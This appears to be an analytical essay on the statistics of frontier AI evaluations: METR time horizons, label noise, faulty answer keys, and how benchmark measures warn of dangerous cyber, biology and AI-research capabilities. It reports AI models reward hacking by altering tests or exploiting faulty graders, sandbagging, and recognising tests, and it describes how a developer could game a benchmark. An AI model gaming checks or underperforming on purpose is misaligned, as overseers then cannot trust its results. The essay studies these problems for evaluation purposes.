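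A single success is just as hard to interpret. One success in ten runs is compatible with a success rate as low as 0.5% or as high as 39%, using the same 95% standard for each limit. If the success is real, it proves that the model can solve the item, but it gives little information about how often.

Testing a model with only a few runs makes its record too low on average, because every extra run is another chance to raise it. Having few runs also makes a frontier or an average score noisier, but does not bias them.

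Running a model again on the same items helps much less than adding new items. In METR's data, a model's runs on the same task usually all succeed or all fail, so later runs add little information to the first. Nguyen and Fithian's fuller statistical model therefore gives less weight to each run when a model has made many runs on the same task.

The standard error of a success rate on a group of K items, with n runs on each, is

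√( P(1 − P)/K × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) )

where P is the average success rate and ρ is the correlation between two runs on the same item. Suppose P is 50% and ρ is 0.5. With 14 items, the standard error is 13.4 percentage points for one run per item and 10.2 for six. Even unlimited runs would reduce it only to 9.4. Twenty-eight items with one run each give the same 9.4, for a third as many runs as six on each of the 14.

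### Why the hardest labels tend to be too high

The difficulty label on a long task is a rough measurement. METR compared different people's times on the same tasks and concluded that 80% of individual times are within about a factor of three of the task's true length. Where METR has no usable times, it relies on estimates, and 80% of those are within a factor of four. In natural logarithms, the standard deviation of the error is 0.78 for individual times and 1.05 for estimates. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks, including most of the longest, have no valid human time.

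These errors can go either way, but overestimates are more common among the tasks with the longest labels, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. A task labeled 16 hours could be a 6-hour task that someone overestimated or a 40-hour task that someone underestimated. If the set contains more 6-hour tasks than 40-hour tasks, the first mistake will happen more often.

Let y be the logarithm of a task's label, μ the average log length in the set, τ the standard deviation of the true log lengths, and σ the standard deviation of the label error. If the true log lengths and the errors both follow bell curves, the expected true log length is

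μ + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (y − μ)

The fraction is always less than 1, so it pulls the estimate from the label towards the average. For example, in a set that averages one hour with a spread τ of 1.5, a task labeled 16 hours with a label error of 1.05 is expected to take about 6.4 hours. There is an 80% chance that its true length is between about 2 and 19 hours.

Better timing reduces the correction.

| Source of the 16-hour label | Label error σ | Expected true length |
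|---|---|---|
| An estimate | 1.05 | 6.4 hours |
| One successful timed attempt | 0.78 | 8.9 hours |
| Four successful timed attempts | 0.39 | 13.4 hours |

The example probably exaggerates the problem for METR, whose tasks range from one second to 30 hours. With a spread of 3 instead of 1.5, the expected length of the first task would be 11.8 hours.

A record is likely to be further off than the formula implies. If ten tasks are labeled 16 hours, a model will tend to solve the ones that actually take less time, so the label on its hardest solved task is especially likely to be too high. Label noise also raises the 50% horizons of the strongest models, but it lowers 80% horizons, because some tasks with short labels actually take a long time and the models fail them. The average score doesn't use the labels, so it doesn't change.

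METR estimated the effect in two ways. Capping the labels at eight hours reduced recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. The other method, SIMEX, adds more noise to the labels, measures how the horizon changes as the noise increases, and extends that trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise. SIMEX reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised its 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes.

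The second correction is very uncertain because nobody can test it on noiseless data. METR can't rule out a true reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. But the correction did make estimates of Opus 4.6's horizon depend less on the choice of curve, which makes it more believable. That choice made a large difference before the correction. Afterwards, the four curves METR could compare all gave between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes.

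The estimated rate of progress is much less sensitive to these errors. ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data in November 2026, including the uncertainty in human times when estimating the horizons and the trend. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The confidence intervals on the horizons widened by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

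Multiplying every task length by the same factor multiplies every model's horizon by that factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged. Even an error that affects only the newest model may not matter much for forecasts. A 36% reduction in its horizon is about two-thirds of a doubling, or a little over two months of progress at the latest rate.

An error that grows or shrinks with task length would be worse. If the stronger programmers METR timed tended to do the harder tasks, the time labels on those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and asked METR for the data. METR acknowledges a related problem. Most of the longer tasks have estimated times instead of measured ones, so a consistent error in the estimates could distort how much progress seemed to speed up in 2025.

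For even longer tasks, it is unclear what the label should measure. Cotra observes that several people can rarely share a one-hour debugging job, but a team would normally divide up a project that takes one person a month. A colleague of Cotra's therefore proposed measuring the calendar time a large team would need. The same project might be labeled as several months for one person but a few weeks for a large team.

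### How slips on short tasks lengthen a horizon

As Lewis noted, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon would be shorter if the model did better on easy tasks. When METR counted all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

METR's logistic fit penalizes surprising failures heavily. The fitted curve is the one that makes the actual results most probable, and it predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% has a log probability of −6.9, compared with −0.7 for a failure on a task near the horizon, where the predicted rate is about 50%. One failure on a very short task therefore counts against a curve as much as ten failures near the horizon.

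A shallower curve gives such slips a higher probability. But it predicts more success on very long tasks, where METR has few results to test the prediction, so its predicted success rate falls to 50% at a longer task length. Slopes of 0.6 and 0.95 approximately reproduce the horizons before and after METR's change, respectively.

| Task length | Predicted success, actual results | Predicted success, no failures under 15 minutes |
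|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 2 hours | 75% | 81% |
| 5.5 hours | 61% | 61% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

The two curves meet at about 5.5 hours. Removing the slips raises the predictions for tasks shorter than that and lowers them for longer tasks, even though the model's results on long tasks do not change.

METR tried other curves that are less sensitive to slips. One caps the predicted success rate at 99.5%, and others follow the data without assuming a fixed shape. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that the shared slope was more accurate than METR's separate slopes on 11 of their 12 measures.

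An error in METR's own program had a similar effect until March 2026. The program penalized steep slopes, which made every curve a little too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving a typical one-hour task. Its success rate over all one-hour tasks will be below 80%, since it loses more on the harder ones than it gains on the easier ones, so its true 80% horizon is less than an hour.

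A commenter on the post replied that METR's curve already allows for this. METR fits the curve to the results on all its tasks, easy and hard, so differences in difficulty make the curve shallower and the 80% horizon shorter. The commenter seems right about METR's method, though the curve may still have the wrong shape. The post's other finding, that four different growth trends fit the past data equally well but give very different forecasts, doesn't depend on this dispute.

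### Which hard items are in the test

About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them, deliberately or by accident. To check, METR recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of Opus 4.6's improvement over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from the five tasks that METR uses from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On four of the five, Opus 4.5 succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 between 86% and 100%. METR found little sign that leaked solutions caused the improvement. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and simple checks didn't suggest that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other tasks that, like those in RE-Bench, involve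 optimising something.

A handful of tasks that suited one model probably accounted for most of the difference between the 7-hour and 12-hour horizons. Both figures are valid because they describe different mixes of work. A frontier adjusts for the number of hard tasks in a test, but not for their type.

A developer could take advantage of the small number of hard tasks in a test. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the original set had only 14 tasks in an important range of a few hours. Many were cybersecurity contests, and public descriptions showed what the tasks were about. The post suggests that training on such contests would lengthen a model's horizon. It also suggests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored zero on tasks of two to four hours probably because the six tasks in that range were mostly cybersecurity contests, and developers were then cautious about cybersecurity skills.

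### False successes

A lucky guess distorts a model's record, meaning the hardest problem it has solved, much more than its average score. Suppose a test has 100 problems that are all beyond the model, with answers from 0 to 999, as in the AIME. If the model guesses at random on ten runs of each problem, its expected average score is only 0.1%, but it has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer right and setting a false record. Requiring two correct answers to the same problem reduces that chance to less than half a percent.

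That rule doesn't help when a model can repeat a false success. A model that has memorised a leaked answer may give it every time. A model may also find a way to make the scoring program accept work that doesn't do the task, which is called reward hacking, for example by changing the tests meant to check its code.

Suppose a test has 100 research problems. Two have faulty graders that the model exploits on every run, and the model has a 1% chance of legitimately solving each of the other 98 on any run. The expected numbers of problems counted as solved are as follows.

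| Rule for counting an item as solved | Real successes | False successes |
|---|---|---|
| Success in a single run | 1.0 | 2 |
| At least one success in ten runs | 9.4 | 2 |
| At least two successes in ten runs | 0.4 | 2 |

On a single run, the two exploited items outnumber the one real success and raise the average score from 1% to 3%. Requiring two successes in ten runs increases the share of passing items that are false from two-thirds to five-sixths, because it removes nearly all the real successes and leaves both false ones.

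The same two graders would have little effect on an easier test. If the model solved 60% of the problems without exploits, it would probably solve at least one of the two affected problems anyway, and the exploits would raise its expected average by only 0.8 points.

Some failures are false too. A run may fail because the testing software broke or the model reached its output limit. METR says it often has to restart runs or repair tasks, and checks whether each model had a large enough budget. These errors make all three measures too low.

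### Wrong answer keys

If an item's answer key is wrong, a model gets credit only by giving the same wrong answer. When a share e of the keys is wrong and no model reproduces the errors, no average score can exceed 1 − e. Wrong keys also shrink the differences between models. If a third of the keys are wrong, models that solve 60% and 90% of the correctly keyed items will score 40% and 60% overall.

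Faulty questions tend to collect among the hardest. Designers often keep only the questions that current models fail, and a question with a wrong answer key will nearly always pass that filter. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answer keys, and models fail 20% of the 950 sound ones. The designers then keep 190 sound questions and 50 faulty ones, which raises the share of faulty questions from 5% to 21%.

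Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, used a filter of this kind. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a later review of the whole exam, approved 641 questions unchanged, repaired 1,170, and left 689 as uncertain. Seven leading models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised version, and 30 to 40 points higher on items whose question or answer had been wrong.

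Epoch AI found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, though not all of them would have caused a correct answer to be marked wrong. The May 2026 review suggested that about a third of the problems had fatal errors. If so, no model could honestly have scored above about 67% on the original test, well below the 87% and 88% that Claude Fable 5 later scored.

Wrong answer keys matter most when a model is close to a perfect score. If 10 keys out of 100 are wrong and a model solves 95% of the other 90 items, it will miss about 4.5 of those items and be marked wrong on all 10 with faulty keys. More than two-thirds of its apparent failures will come from errors in the test.

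Errors in the answer key can also create a false record. If testers rank items by how many models fail them, an item with a wrong key will look like one of the hardest in the test. The first model credited with solving it will be the first to give the wrong answer in the key.

### What the remedies cost

If a model fails all 10 runs on a problem, its true success rate could plausibly still be as high as 26%. Lowering that upper limit to 3% takes 100 runs, all of them failures. Adamczewski and Bloom's test of Erdős problems limited each attempt to $300, so 100 runs on a single conjecture could cost $30,000.

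Requiring several successes adds no work once the runs are done, but it discards some real successes that are rare. A model with a 10% chance of solving an item has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs, but only a 26% chance of succeeding at least twice. Testers can report both counts so readers can see how many items the model solved only once.

Inspecting solutions is the best defence against exploited graders, and it can also expose lucky guesses and some leaked answers. It takes expert time, though a model near its limit usually has only a few successes on the hardest items to check. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, which several people then review. The runs should take about a day, but the whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. Reviewers need to inspect failures as well, because checking only the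 successes would remove only the errors that favour the model.

Giving every model the same slope requires no new data. In METR's analysis, it lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to a little over eight hours, and correcting for label noise then changed the result by 6%, compared with 36% for the usual curve. But it also makes every model's 80% horizon the same fraction of its 50% horizon. This is acceptable for following a trend, but it hides differences in reliability that matter to someone choosing a model for routine work.

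Adding items near the frontier is the only way to fix a shortage of them, and it is the most expensive remedy. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) narrowed the intervals by more than doubling the number of tasks that take eight hours or longer. If half of human attempts fail and failures take as long as successes, METR would need eight attempts, or 128 hours of skilled work, to get four successful times on a 16-hour task. Twenty such tasks would take 2,560 hours, slightly more than all the human attempts recorded for the original study. Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks in November 2026, but human timings for tasks of that length are even more expensive.

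Measuring horizons at high success rates takes far more tasks. METR estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 very varied tasks in each range of lengths. That matches the last row of the zero-success table, since a model that solved all 300 would have a failure rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% were faulty, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would appear to be zero.

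## Predicting dangerous capabilities

Safety decisions often depend on a few very hard tasks, where the record and the difficulty frontier are least accurate. The average score is steadier, but most of the problems it covers may have little to do with the danger. The best warning sign also depends on the attack, because an attacker who can try hundreds of times needs only one success, while one following a long plan needs every step to work.

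### The wording of the thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred. A separate threshold covers AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out sabotage.

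The policy also has a threshold for automated research, which Anthropic currently tests only for AI research. Anthropic's models would cross it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observed or expected "double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities and automation was a plausible cause of much of the increase.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year triples computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in a year. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years. Automated research therefore has to triple the rate of algorithmic progress to double the overall rate.

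Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but OpenAI's does. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI won't release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High capability could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while Critical capability could open up new ones. In cybersecurity, a Critical model could find and exploit serious flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In AI research, a High model would help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

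The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" for similar risks. It also includes early-warning tests, with alert levels that a model is expected to reach before it becomes dangerous.

None of these frameworks ties a threshold to a particular benchmark and passing score. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, notes that the framework doesn't describe the evaluations in detail. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has reached a threshold. In practice, the companies have used several kinds of evidence.

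| Threshold | Main evidence | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled pace of AI progress (Anthropic) | Trend in an index of many benchmarks | Average scores over time, plus judgment |
| Replacement of research staff (Anthropic) | Long research tasks and staff surveys | Difficulty frontier, plus judgment |
| Critical cyber capability (OpenAI) | Cyber and coding evaluations, expert assessments | Results on hard tasks, plus judgment |
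| Help with biological weapons (all three) | Tests of technical knowledge, expert assessments | Average score, plus judgment |

Expert judgment has a part in every row, because someone has to decide whether the test resembles the danger closely enough.

### One success in many tries

A model that succeeds at a task 1% of the time has a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 independent tries (1 − 0.99^300). Its average benchmark score on that task would be only 1%, and the task would be far above its 50% frontier. Testers could detect the danger only from the record, and only if they ran the task enough times. With ten runs, they would have less than a 10% chance of seeing a success.

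The cost per success matters more to an attacker than the success rate. If each try costs $10 and works 1% of the time, a success costs $1,000 on average. Making the model ten times cheaper to run would lower that figure as much as making it succeed ten times as often, but only the higher success rate would show up in a benchmark score.

Rare successes are most dangerous when the attacker can easily tell which try worked. An attacker can run a program meant to break into a computer and see whether it gets in. Plans for a difficult laboratory procedure are much harder to check. Suppose a model writes 300 plans and 1% of them, or about three, are sound. A reviewer who accepts all the sound plans and 2% of the others will also approve about six bad ones.

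### Many steps in a row

If a plan has ten steps and a model completes each one 90% of the time, it completes the whole plan only 35% of the time (0.9^10). To complete the whole plan 95% of the time, it must complete each step about 99.5% of the time.

An average score on the separate steps is a poor guide to this kind of danger. When the success rate per step rises from 50% to 90%, the chance of finishing all ten steps rises from 0.1% to 35%. A further rise of only nine points, to 99% per step, brings that chance to 90%. The record doesn't help much either, since it shows whether the model has ever completed the hardest step but not how reliably it completes the other nine.

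A model that notices its mistakes is much more dangerous. If it can safely repeat any failed step once, a 90% success rate per step becomes 99%, and its chance of finishing a ten-step plan rises from 35% to 90%. An attacker who can only restart the whole plan would need seven attempts to get a 95% chance of finishing at least once.

The Rasch formula can put both dangers on one scale. In the table, the second and third columns are for a single task of the stated difficulty, and the last column is for a plan with ten steps of that difficulty.

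| Difficulty relative to the model's ability | One try | At least one success in 300 tries | Ten steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units harder | 0.25% | 52% | Almost 0% |
| 4 units harder | 1.8% | 99.6% | Almost 0% |
| Equal | 50% | Almost 100% | 0.1% |
| 2 units easier | 88% | Almost 100% | 28% |
| 4 units easier | 98% | Almost 100% | 83% |

An attacker with 300 tries has an even chance of success when the task is about six units above the model's ability. The ten-step plan has an even chance only when its steps are about 2.6 units below the model's ability. A warning based on a 50% frontier would therefore come far too late for the repeated attempts and well ahead of time for the ten-step plan.

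### When tries and steps depend on each other

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but often they aren't. In METR's data, runs on the same task tend to all succeed or all fail. Suppose a model with a 1% success rate can always break into 1% of computer systems and never into the rest. An attacker who needs to get into one particular system still has only a 1% chance after 300 tries. But if any system will do, the attacker can try 300 different ones, and the chance of getting into at least one is 95% again.

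Failed tries can also change the odds for later ones. A failed break-in may alert a network's defenders, who then close the gap, and an AI company may block an account after enough suspicious requests. If each failure carries a 5% chance of getting the attacker blocked for good, an attacker with a 1% success rate per try has only about a 17% chance of ever succeeding, even with unlimited tries planned.

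Steps also depend on each other. If a model completes each of ten steps 90% of the time, multiplying those rates gives a 35% chance of completing all ten, but this assumes that failures at different steps are unrelated. The actual chance could be as high as 90%, if all ten steps fail together in the same tenth of the runs, or as low as 0%, if every run fails at exactly one step.

Testing each step separately, with a clean start each time, also misses errors that carry over, such as a wrong assumption at step 2 that ruins step 7. Multiplying the separate success rates then overestimates the model's chance of completing the whole plan, so there is no good substitute for testing the plan from start to finish.

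### Cyber abilities

Cybench, a 2024 benchmark, consists of 40 tasks from four hacking competitions. Each task's difficulty is measured by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranges from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. At launch, the best model solved 17.5% of the tasks without hints, and no model solved one that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes. That 11-minute limit showed more clearly than the average score how much difficulty remained. First-solve times come from the fastest team in a competition, so they aren't comparable with METR's task lengths. Leading models now solve nearly all of Cybench, so it can't give warning when models become able to solve harder tasks.

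The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built longer tests called cyber ranges, which are practice networks for simulated attacks. AISI tested models released over 18 months on a range with 32 steps, giving each the same budget. The average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten runs and averaged 22 steps across all ten.

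On this range, the average number of steps completed rose for a year and a half while the share of completed attacks stayed at zero. That share then went to 30% with one new model, so counting only completed attacks would have given no warning. The best partial run was also informative, because it had already reached the point that the next model would reach on average.

But AISI couldn't have predicted from the average when the first complete attack would come. With the same larger budget as Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. If each step had the same chance of success and a failure ended the run, that average would imply that Opus 4.6 finished about a fifth of its runs, but it finished none. It may have been stuck at a few hard steps, or it may have been unlucky, since the number of runs was small.

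AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured in human working time. In late 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, the length would have grown by only about a fifth between the February and April models, so the trend was little help in predicting the results on the range.

Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, concluded that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical gain in discovering them was unclear. A single average for "cyber ability" would have combined a skill that had jumped with one that may not have. AISI's ranges also have no active defenders, so a model that succeeds in three of ten attempts there might do worse against people who are watching for it.

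In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, its next major model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on evaluations that were only a few days old and on expert assessments. The announcement gives no scores, so it isn't evidence for one measure over another. It does suggest that a measure giving a few months' notice would be much more useful than one that is slightly more accurate on the day.

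### AI research

METR's time horizon gave an early sign of faster progress in AI research skills. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after that model, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, while the older trend would have predicted about six. But the estimate's confidence interval was very wide and included six hours. Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative. This was a reasonable reading of the evidence, though the measurement alone couldn't prove it.

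Anthropic also relied on the judgment of its own researchers. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* recounts that, for an earlier version of its threshold, Anthropic asked them whether Claude could replace an entry-level colleague, and they said no. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report again used a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed that report in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about risk, because it had a small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed, based on other evidence including its own tests, that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind.

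METR also objected that the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. This turned out to be important, because researchers who ask only whether a model can replace a colleague may keep answering "no" while research speeds up considerably.

In the autumn METR studied that pace directly for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines average scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results.

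| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Anthropic's threshold is a factor of two, which is close to the middle of the confidence interval. The index is therefore good evidence that progress has sped up, but it does little to show which side of the threshold Anthropic is on. The figure is lower when all developers are included. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

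The threshold also depends on the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. But Anthropic removed from the report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR arrived at these figures.

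Even experts with access to the private data disagreed about whether and when the threshold had been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed it by 15 July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97, but that most of the researchers involved at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards "not yet".

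A benchmark trend can only show faster progress after a delay. Suppose an index normally rises ten points a year and the pace suddenly doubles. If an analyst compares two models whose scores each have a standard error of two points, the gain beyond the old trend must reach about 5.5 points to clearly exceed the noise. That takes between six and seven months, and the research behind the first faster gains took place before that period began. Comparing more models would shorten the delay but couldn't remove it.

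Anthropic has acknowledged this delay. Zinner compares three versions of its share prospectus. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and in early November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, since a company can expect its pace to double before any single model has doubled it.

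In this case, average scores and time horizons both moved before the record did. The trends sped up while AI still couldn't, by METR's account, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. We can't separate the average from the frontier here, because time horizons rise almost in step with average scores on METR's tasks.

It is also unclear how far faster growth in benchmark scores reflects faster progress in research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. WeirdML showed no acceleration, which may be because models work on it without outside tools or because there is too little early data to detect a change. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist Newsroom America quotes, wasn't surprised that models did badly on the judgment tasks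 in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, and welcomed the move to more creative tests.

### A biology test with a disputed meaning

The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions matched to their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%, better than 94% of the experts. These are average scores, and the test had no difficulty scale for estimating the hardest problem a model could solve. There was also no record of a model helping a beginner through real laboratory work.

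Anthropic responded to results of this kind by releasing Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind took similar steps with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* explains that the companies could neither prove that their models posed a weapons risk nor rule it out.

People disagree about whether a model that answers questions well can also help someone carry out a long practical task. Active Site, a research organisation, tested this in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Half could use AI models and the internet, and half could use only the internet. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the main series of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those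 differences was statistically significant.

This result counts against the view that a high score on questions already meant a large practical danger, but it doesn't rule that danger out. So few people finished that the 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from about 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 points in favour of the AI group. AI could have nearly doubled the completion rate and the trial might still not have detected it. The participants also used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than those of late 2026.

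The average score moved first in this trial, and it was the only one of the three measures available. The change may have been an early warning or a false alarm, but the trial was too small to tell which.

### Comparing the measures as predictors

No published study seems to have calculated an average, a frontier and a record from the same runs and compared how well each predicted the same later dangerous capability. The closest studies test one measure at a time.

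Naam found that forecasts of time horizons far exceeded OpenAI's and Google's internal figures. The forecasts in AI 2027, a widely read scenario, were over 110 times as long. But the internal tasks differ from METR's, and Naam didn't test whether average scores would have predicted any better. Time horizons rose faster than Cotra forecast, however, though that forecast used past horizons to predict later ones rather than harm. The laboratory trial measured something closer to real risk, but with only one generation of models.

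The cases support only limited conclusions, but in each one a measure with many small gradations gave an earlier signal than a test of complete success. Partial progress on AISI's range rose long before any model completed it. In AI research, average scores began rising faster before models could do the most important work on their own. In biology, models had a high average score before there was convincing evidence that they provided practical help.

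That pattern is partly built into the measures. A complete success needs all the parts to work, so partial successes will normally come first. It is more useful to compare how many months of warning each measure gives and how often it gives a false alarm. The false alarm rate can't be estimated from cases chosen because a dangerous capability did appear. Three cases would be too few anyway, since one or the other of two equally good measures would come first in all three a quarter of the time.

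A proper test would fix the measures in advance. Researchers could give every new model the same set of cyber tasks, publish all three measures and an alarm level for each, and record when a model first completes an unseen cyber range. After a dozen or so ranges, they could compare how much warning each measure gave and count the false alarms. The hardest part would be keeping the tasks secret and unchanged for long enough.

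### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do a task. Evaluators have to check that the model didn't exploit a faulty grader or copy a leaked answer, and that the task resembles the dangerous one it stands in for. Further runs then measure how often the model succeeds.

Ruling a capability out is much harder, and repeated failure is weak evidence. If a model fails 300 independent runs, its success rate could still be as high as 1%, which would give an attacker with 300 tries a 95% chance of success. To be 95% confident that such an attacker has at most a 5% chance, testers would need about 17,500 runs without a success. In general, they need about 58 failures for every try the attacker can make.

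Testers also need strong elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model by giving it good tools, careful instructions and a large enough budget, or by training it further on similar tasks. If a determined attacker can get a 1% success rate from a model but the testers' weaker setup gets only 0.1%, the testers would have about a 74% chance of seeing no successes in 300 runs.

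A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the areas where it is still developing threat models and evaluations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two related limitations of the company's safety case: its models may have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, and they may recognise tests more often than it thinks. Running the tests more times wouldn't resolve either limitation.

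Because direct proof is so expensive, testers usually look for an easier task that the model would have to master first. A model that reliably fails a necessary step can't complete the plan by that route. This is a good argument when the step is necessary, but the model may find a way around it, or a human attacker may do it for the model. This method also works only while models fail the easier tasks, and Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

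### The cost of false alarms

Stronger safeguards cost something even when they turn out to be unnecessary. They can delay a useful model or block legitimate work by biologists and security researchers. If a false alarm costs F and a missed danger costs M, a developer should act when the probability of danger is above

F / (F + M)

If missing a danger is 20 times as costly as a false alarm, the developer should act at any probability above about 5%.

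Most alarms at that level will be false. For example, a company might test 20 models, two of them dangerous, with a test that catches 95% of dangerous models but also flags 20% of safe ones. On average, the test would flag 1.9 dangerous models and 3.6 safe ones, so about 65% of the alarms would be false. Acting on them is still sensible, because a flagged model has about a 35% chance of being dangerous, far above 5%.

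People may stop taking such warnings seriously. "We cannot rule it out" could describe a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous or one with a 60% chance, and these call for different responses. A developer could publish its estimated probability, which would let outsiders check over the years whether about a fifth of its 20% warnings came true.

A developer could also respond in stages. Anthropic suggests in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. A rising average or a single success on a hard task could then trigger measures such as closer monitoring and more tests, while the most demanding safeguards would wait for stronger evidence. This works only if the later tests are ready before the model is, and OpenAI had just a few days with Astra.
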